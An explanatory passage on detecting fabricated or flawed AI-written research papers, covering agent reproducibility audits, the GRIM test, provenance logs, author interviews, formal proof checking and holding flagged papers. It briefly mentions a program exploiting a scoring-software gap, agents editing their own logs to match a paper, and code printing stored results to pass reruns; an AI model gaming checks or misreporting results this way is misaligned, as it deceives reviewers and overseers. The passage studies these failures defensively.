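A result can also be reproducible and still be worthless. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit of 75 papers in which one program got a real, repeatable score by exploiting a gap in the scoring software. Rerunning a badly designed experiment likewise gives the same numbers again. When Tang and colleagues analysed the comments of reviewers who had the code and logs for AI-written papers, 64 of the 282 reviews described badly designed experiments, while only 21 described fabricated results.

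If the code does not run, the paper may still be sound. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, used agents to check 133 figures and tables in 36 papers accepted by the conference STAI-X. The agents could not produce a result for 85, but judged that 68 of these needed no action from the authors. For example, some experiments would have taken longer than the 30 minutes allowed, and some authors could not share private data. Three of the 48 successful runs revealed a problem.

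The authors had filled in a checklist explaining what their code could reproduce. When agents repeated the audit on ten of the papers, they recommended changes to 58% of results with the checklists and 72% without them. The explanations may have prevented unfair complaints or led the agents to drop fair ones, and the experiment does not show which. Dong and colleagues cite a test of another tool in which rewriting the authors' explanations led to better evaluations of unchanged papers. That tool compared the explanations with the manuscript and ran no code, but an agent that runs code might be influenced in the same way if it also reads the explanations.

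Agents that rerun code also make mistakes. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a project in which participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers, and separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 of them. The organisers withdrew one finding that a paper was wrong after discovering that the rerun had compared times in different units.

An audit doesn't take long when the code is available and quick to run. Agents took a median of 40 minutes per paper in Dong and colleagues' repeat audits. Getting the data and code can be harder. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 study that requested data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

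### Numbers that cannot be right

If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A reported average of 3.44 is possible, but 3.45 is not. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised this check, called the GRIM test, for psychology papers. In *The GRIM Test* (2017), they found at least one impossible average in about half of the 71 papers they could test. The test needs only arithmetic, but it cannot detect errors in samples of 100 or more people when averages are rounded to two decimal places, because every value is then possible.

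An impossible average may be a typing error, and a fabricator can easily avoid impossible averages by inventing a whole dataset and calculating from it. Only about six of the 206 wrongly reported results in *FABSCORE* were classified as mathematically impossible.

*TAB-AUDIT* looks for tables that are merely improbable. Huang and colleagues found that models heavily trained to follow instructions could be worse at this than older models without that training, because they tend to smooth over inconsistencies. The researchers recommend using the method to choose which papers people should examine. Tests on individual records are much more powerful, as Carlisle showed with spreadsheets of patient data, but authors have to supply the records first.

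### Records of where results came from

A provenance record links each number in a paper to the data, code and experimental run that produced it. *VeriLoop* (2026) describes a research system that copies results from its run logs directly into the paper and links the printed numbers to their sources. The system also searches the code for six warning signs, such as a typed-in accuracy figure or invented data that the program uses when a real file is missing. It runs these searches before consulting any outside model, and they incur no model fees.

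Logs are useful because false numbers often contradict them. Such contradictions accounted for 85.9% of the wrongly reported results in *FABSCORE*. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which automated checkers with access to the logs caught nearly all planted failures in experiments, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Links to specific runs should also help with real numbers that a paper attributes to the wrong source, a problem that *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines in papers by AI agents.

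An agent that can edit its own logs can make them match its paper, so a separate program needs to keep the logs. Even then, a log cannot show whether the patients in a clinical trial existed. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) point out in *greCAPTCHA* that keeping and inspecting records also takes time. There appears to be no controlled test of whether requiring records reduces fabrication.

### Asking the authors

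In August 2026, an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) tried talking to authors. Nihar Shah described the trial on the journal's blog in *Asking Authors About Their Own Papers*, which the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026) summarises in *AI代写论文露馅？*. Shah picked 10 papers that were due for rejection without review and invited their authors to a conversation. One author withdrew the paper, another was too busy and a third missed the appointment. Shah met the authors of the other seven:

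- One answered every question.
- Three could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details.
- Three could not answer basic questions about the problem, the notation or the claimed results.

For four of the seven papers, authors could answer basic questions. The sample was small and not random, and every paper was already due for rejection, so the trial does not show how common such authors are at TMLR. It also included no good papers for comparison.

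The author who answered everything had made a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions. Shah rejected that paper too, but allowed a corrected version. So an author's understanding of a paper does not guarantee that the paper is right. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers in the trial, or about three hours each. That would be impractical for a journal that now rejects about 53% of its submissions without review.

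Shah also worked on greCAPTCHA, an automated version of this idea in which a language model writes questions about a paper and its author answers them under supervision. Payan and colleagues tested 31 researchers, each on one of their own papers and one unfamiliar paper. The scores distinguished researchers' own papers from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. Jiqizhixin reports that even the best cut-off would misjudge about one in five genuine authors. The test should catch people who submit AI-written papers they have not read, whether the text is nonsense or a plausible fabrication, but not a knowledgeable author who invented the data.

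### Machine-checked proof

The clearest example of a check that does not depend on prose comes from mathematics. Someone first writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, then accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The explanation in ordinary English is not part of the checker's input, so how fluent it is has no effect on whether the proof is accepted.

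A hypothetical AI-written paper addresses the invariant subspace problem, a famous question in mathematics. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. An operator is a rule for transforming vectors, and a Hilbert space is a space where vectors have lengths and angles. A nontrivial subspace is any subspace other than the whole space and the one that contains only the zero vector. The paper claims to construct an operator with no such subspace, which would make the answer no, and a formal version of its proof passes a proof checker.

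A person must still check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. If the statement left out the words "infinite-dimensional", any operator on a one-dimensional space would be a counterexample, because such a space has no nontrivial subspaces. The checker would correctly accept this proof, but the proof would not address the famous problem. An expert also has to read the definitions behind the statement and make sure that the proof does not rest on extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This is usually far less work than checking the whole argument.

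Formal proofs have traditionally taken experts a long time to write, although AI systems can now do much of the work. The larger limitation is that few scientific claims are theorems. For example, a proof about a simplified model of an AI system cannot show that the real system behaves like the model.

### Holding flagged papers until a person has looked

The reviewers in *BadScientist* often flagged a paper and then gave it an accepting score. A conference can prevent this by requiring a person to examine the flag before anyone accepts the paper. This rule helps with any of the five kinds of input only if another check or a reviewer raises a flag.

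STAI-X used a rule like this. People approved 20 of the agents' complaints, affecting ten papers, and the conference would not publish any of these papers until its authors had dealt with the complaints about it. All ten were eventually cleared.

Some venues, including ICLR, go further and reject papers with invented references. ACL used software to flag citations in the final versions of papers it had accepted in 2026, had senior committee members check every flagged citation, and rejected more than 100 papers that cited nonexistent work. These papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

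A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), raises the question of what readers can infer about the rest of a paper from one invented reference. An invented reference proves that the authors did not check it, but it is much weaker evidence about their experiments. Topaz nearly published one that an AI tool had added while polishing his text. A hold is easier to defend than automatic rejection because it gives an editor time to find out whether the authors were careless elsewhere in the paper.

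How much holding flagged papers disrupts a conference depends on how many genuine papers are flagged by mistake. If a conference held every paper o3 flagged, it would hold nearly half of its genuine submissions, and telling the *BadScientist* reviewers to look harder did not solve the problem. Holding a paper makes more sense when it is flagged for invented references, which a person can confirm quickly.

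Flags on apparently sound work still deserve some care. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor objected to some scientific code that had passed numerical tests. A sample of 20 objections included real differences between the code and its description, as well as faults in the tests. No published trial appears to have measured how many unsound papers a holding rule stops.

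### When a check becomes a target

Once a check decides which papers a conference accepts, authors will try to pass it. Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that this will distort research. She made the same case in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, posted on Gelman's blog in June 2026.

Hullman distinguishes integrity checks, which test whether a paper is what it claims to be, from attempts to measure scientific quality. Integrity checks include whether the references are real and the code works. She worries more about checking for preregistration and for results that hold up under different analyses, which are often treated as signs of quality. If a conference rewards preregistration, authors have a reason to spend less effort on things that software cannot easily detect, such as better theory.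 Promising ideas may also look weak at first. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, was initially less accurate than the one it replaced.

AI makes some of these checks cheap enough to become routine. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) tested how ten published management studies held up under other reasonable analyses, for $28 to $96 per paper. It warns that a paper's result can depend on the choice of analysis without the paper being flawed. Hullman adds that the alternative analyses are not a random sample, so the share that agree with a result is not the probability that it is true.

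Baumann and colleagues want evidence that AI reviewers resist gaming before anyone relies on them. Hullman thinks a reviewer that nobody can game is impossible. She wants developers to state instead what each check is supposed to show, under which assumptions, and how authors might respond to it.

Her objection has less force against integrity checks, because the easiest way to pass one is often to fix the problem it tests for. An author who cites only real papers to pass the check has still removed the invented ones. But authors can game these checks too. A program that prints a stored result will pass every rerun, which is why *FABSCORE* and *VeriLoop* also inspect the code.

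### Teaching reviewers about failure

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, instead suggests improving AI reviewers by publishing failed studies in a structured form and using them to help the reviewers recognize failure. Journals mostly publish successes. Lee cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had promised to publish whatever the outcome. A model trained on the published literature may therefore not treat a paper in which everything works as unusual.

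Lee would label each failed study by whether the method was flawed, a sound experiment found no effect, or the cause is unclear. The closest evidence comes from chemistry, where training a model on failed reactions improved its predictions. Lee says the idea is untested for reviewing and proposes comparing AI reviews written with and without examples of failed studies. Even if the examples helped, the reviewer would still be judging the text, and a fabricator could invent more modest results.
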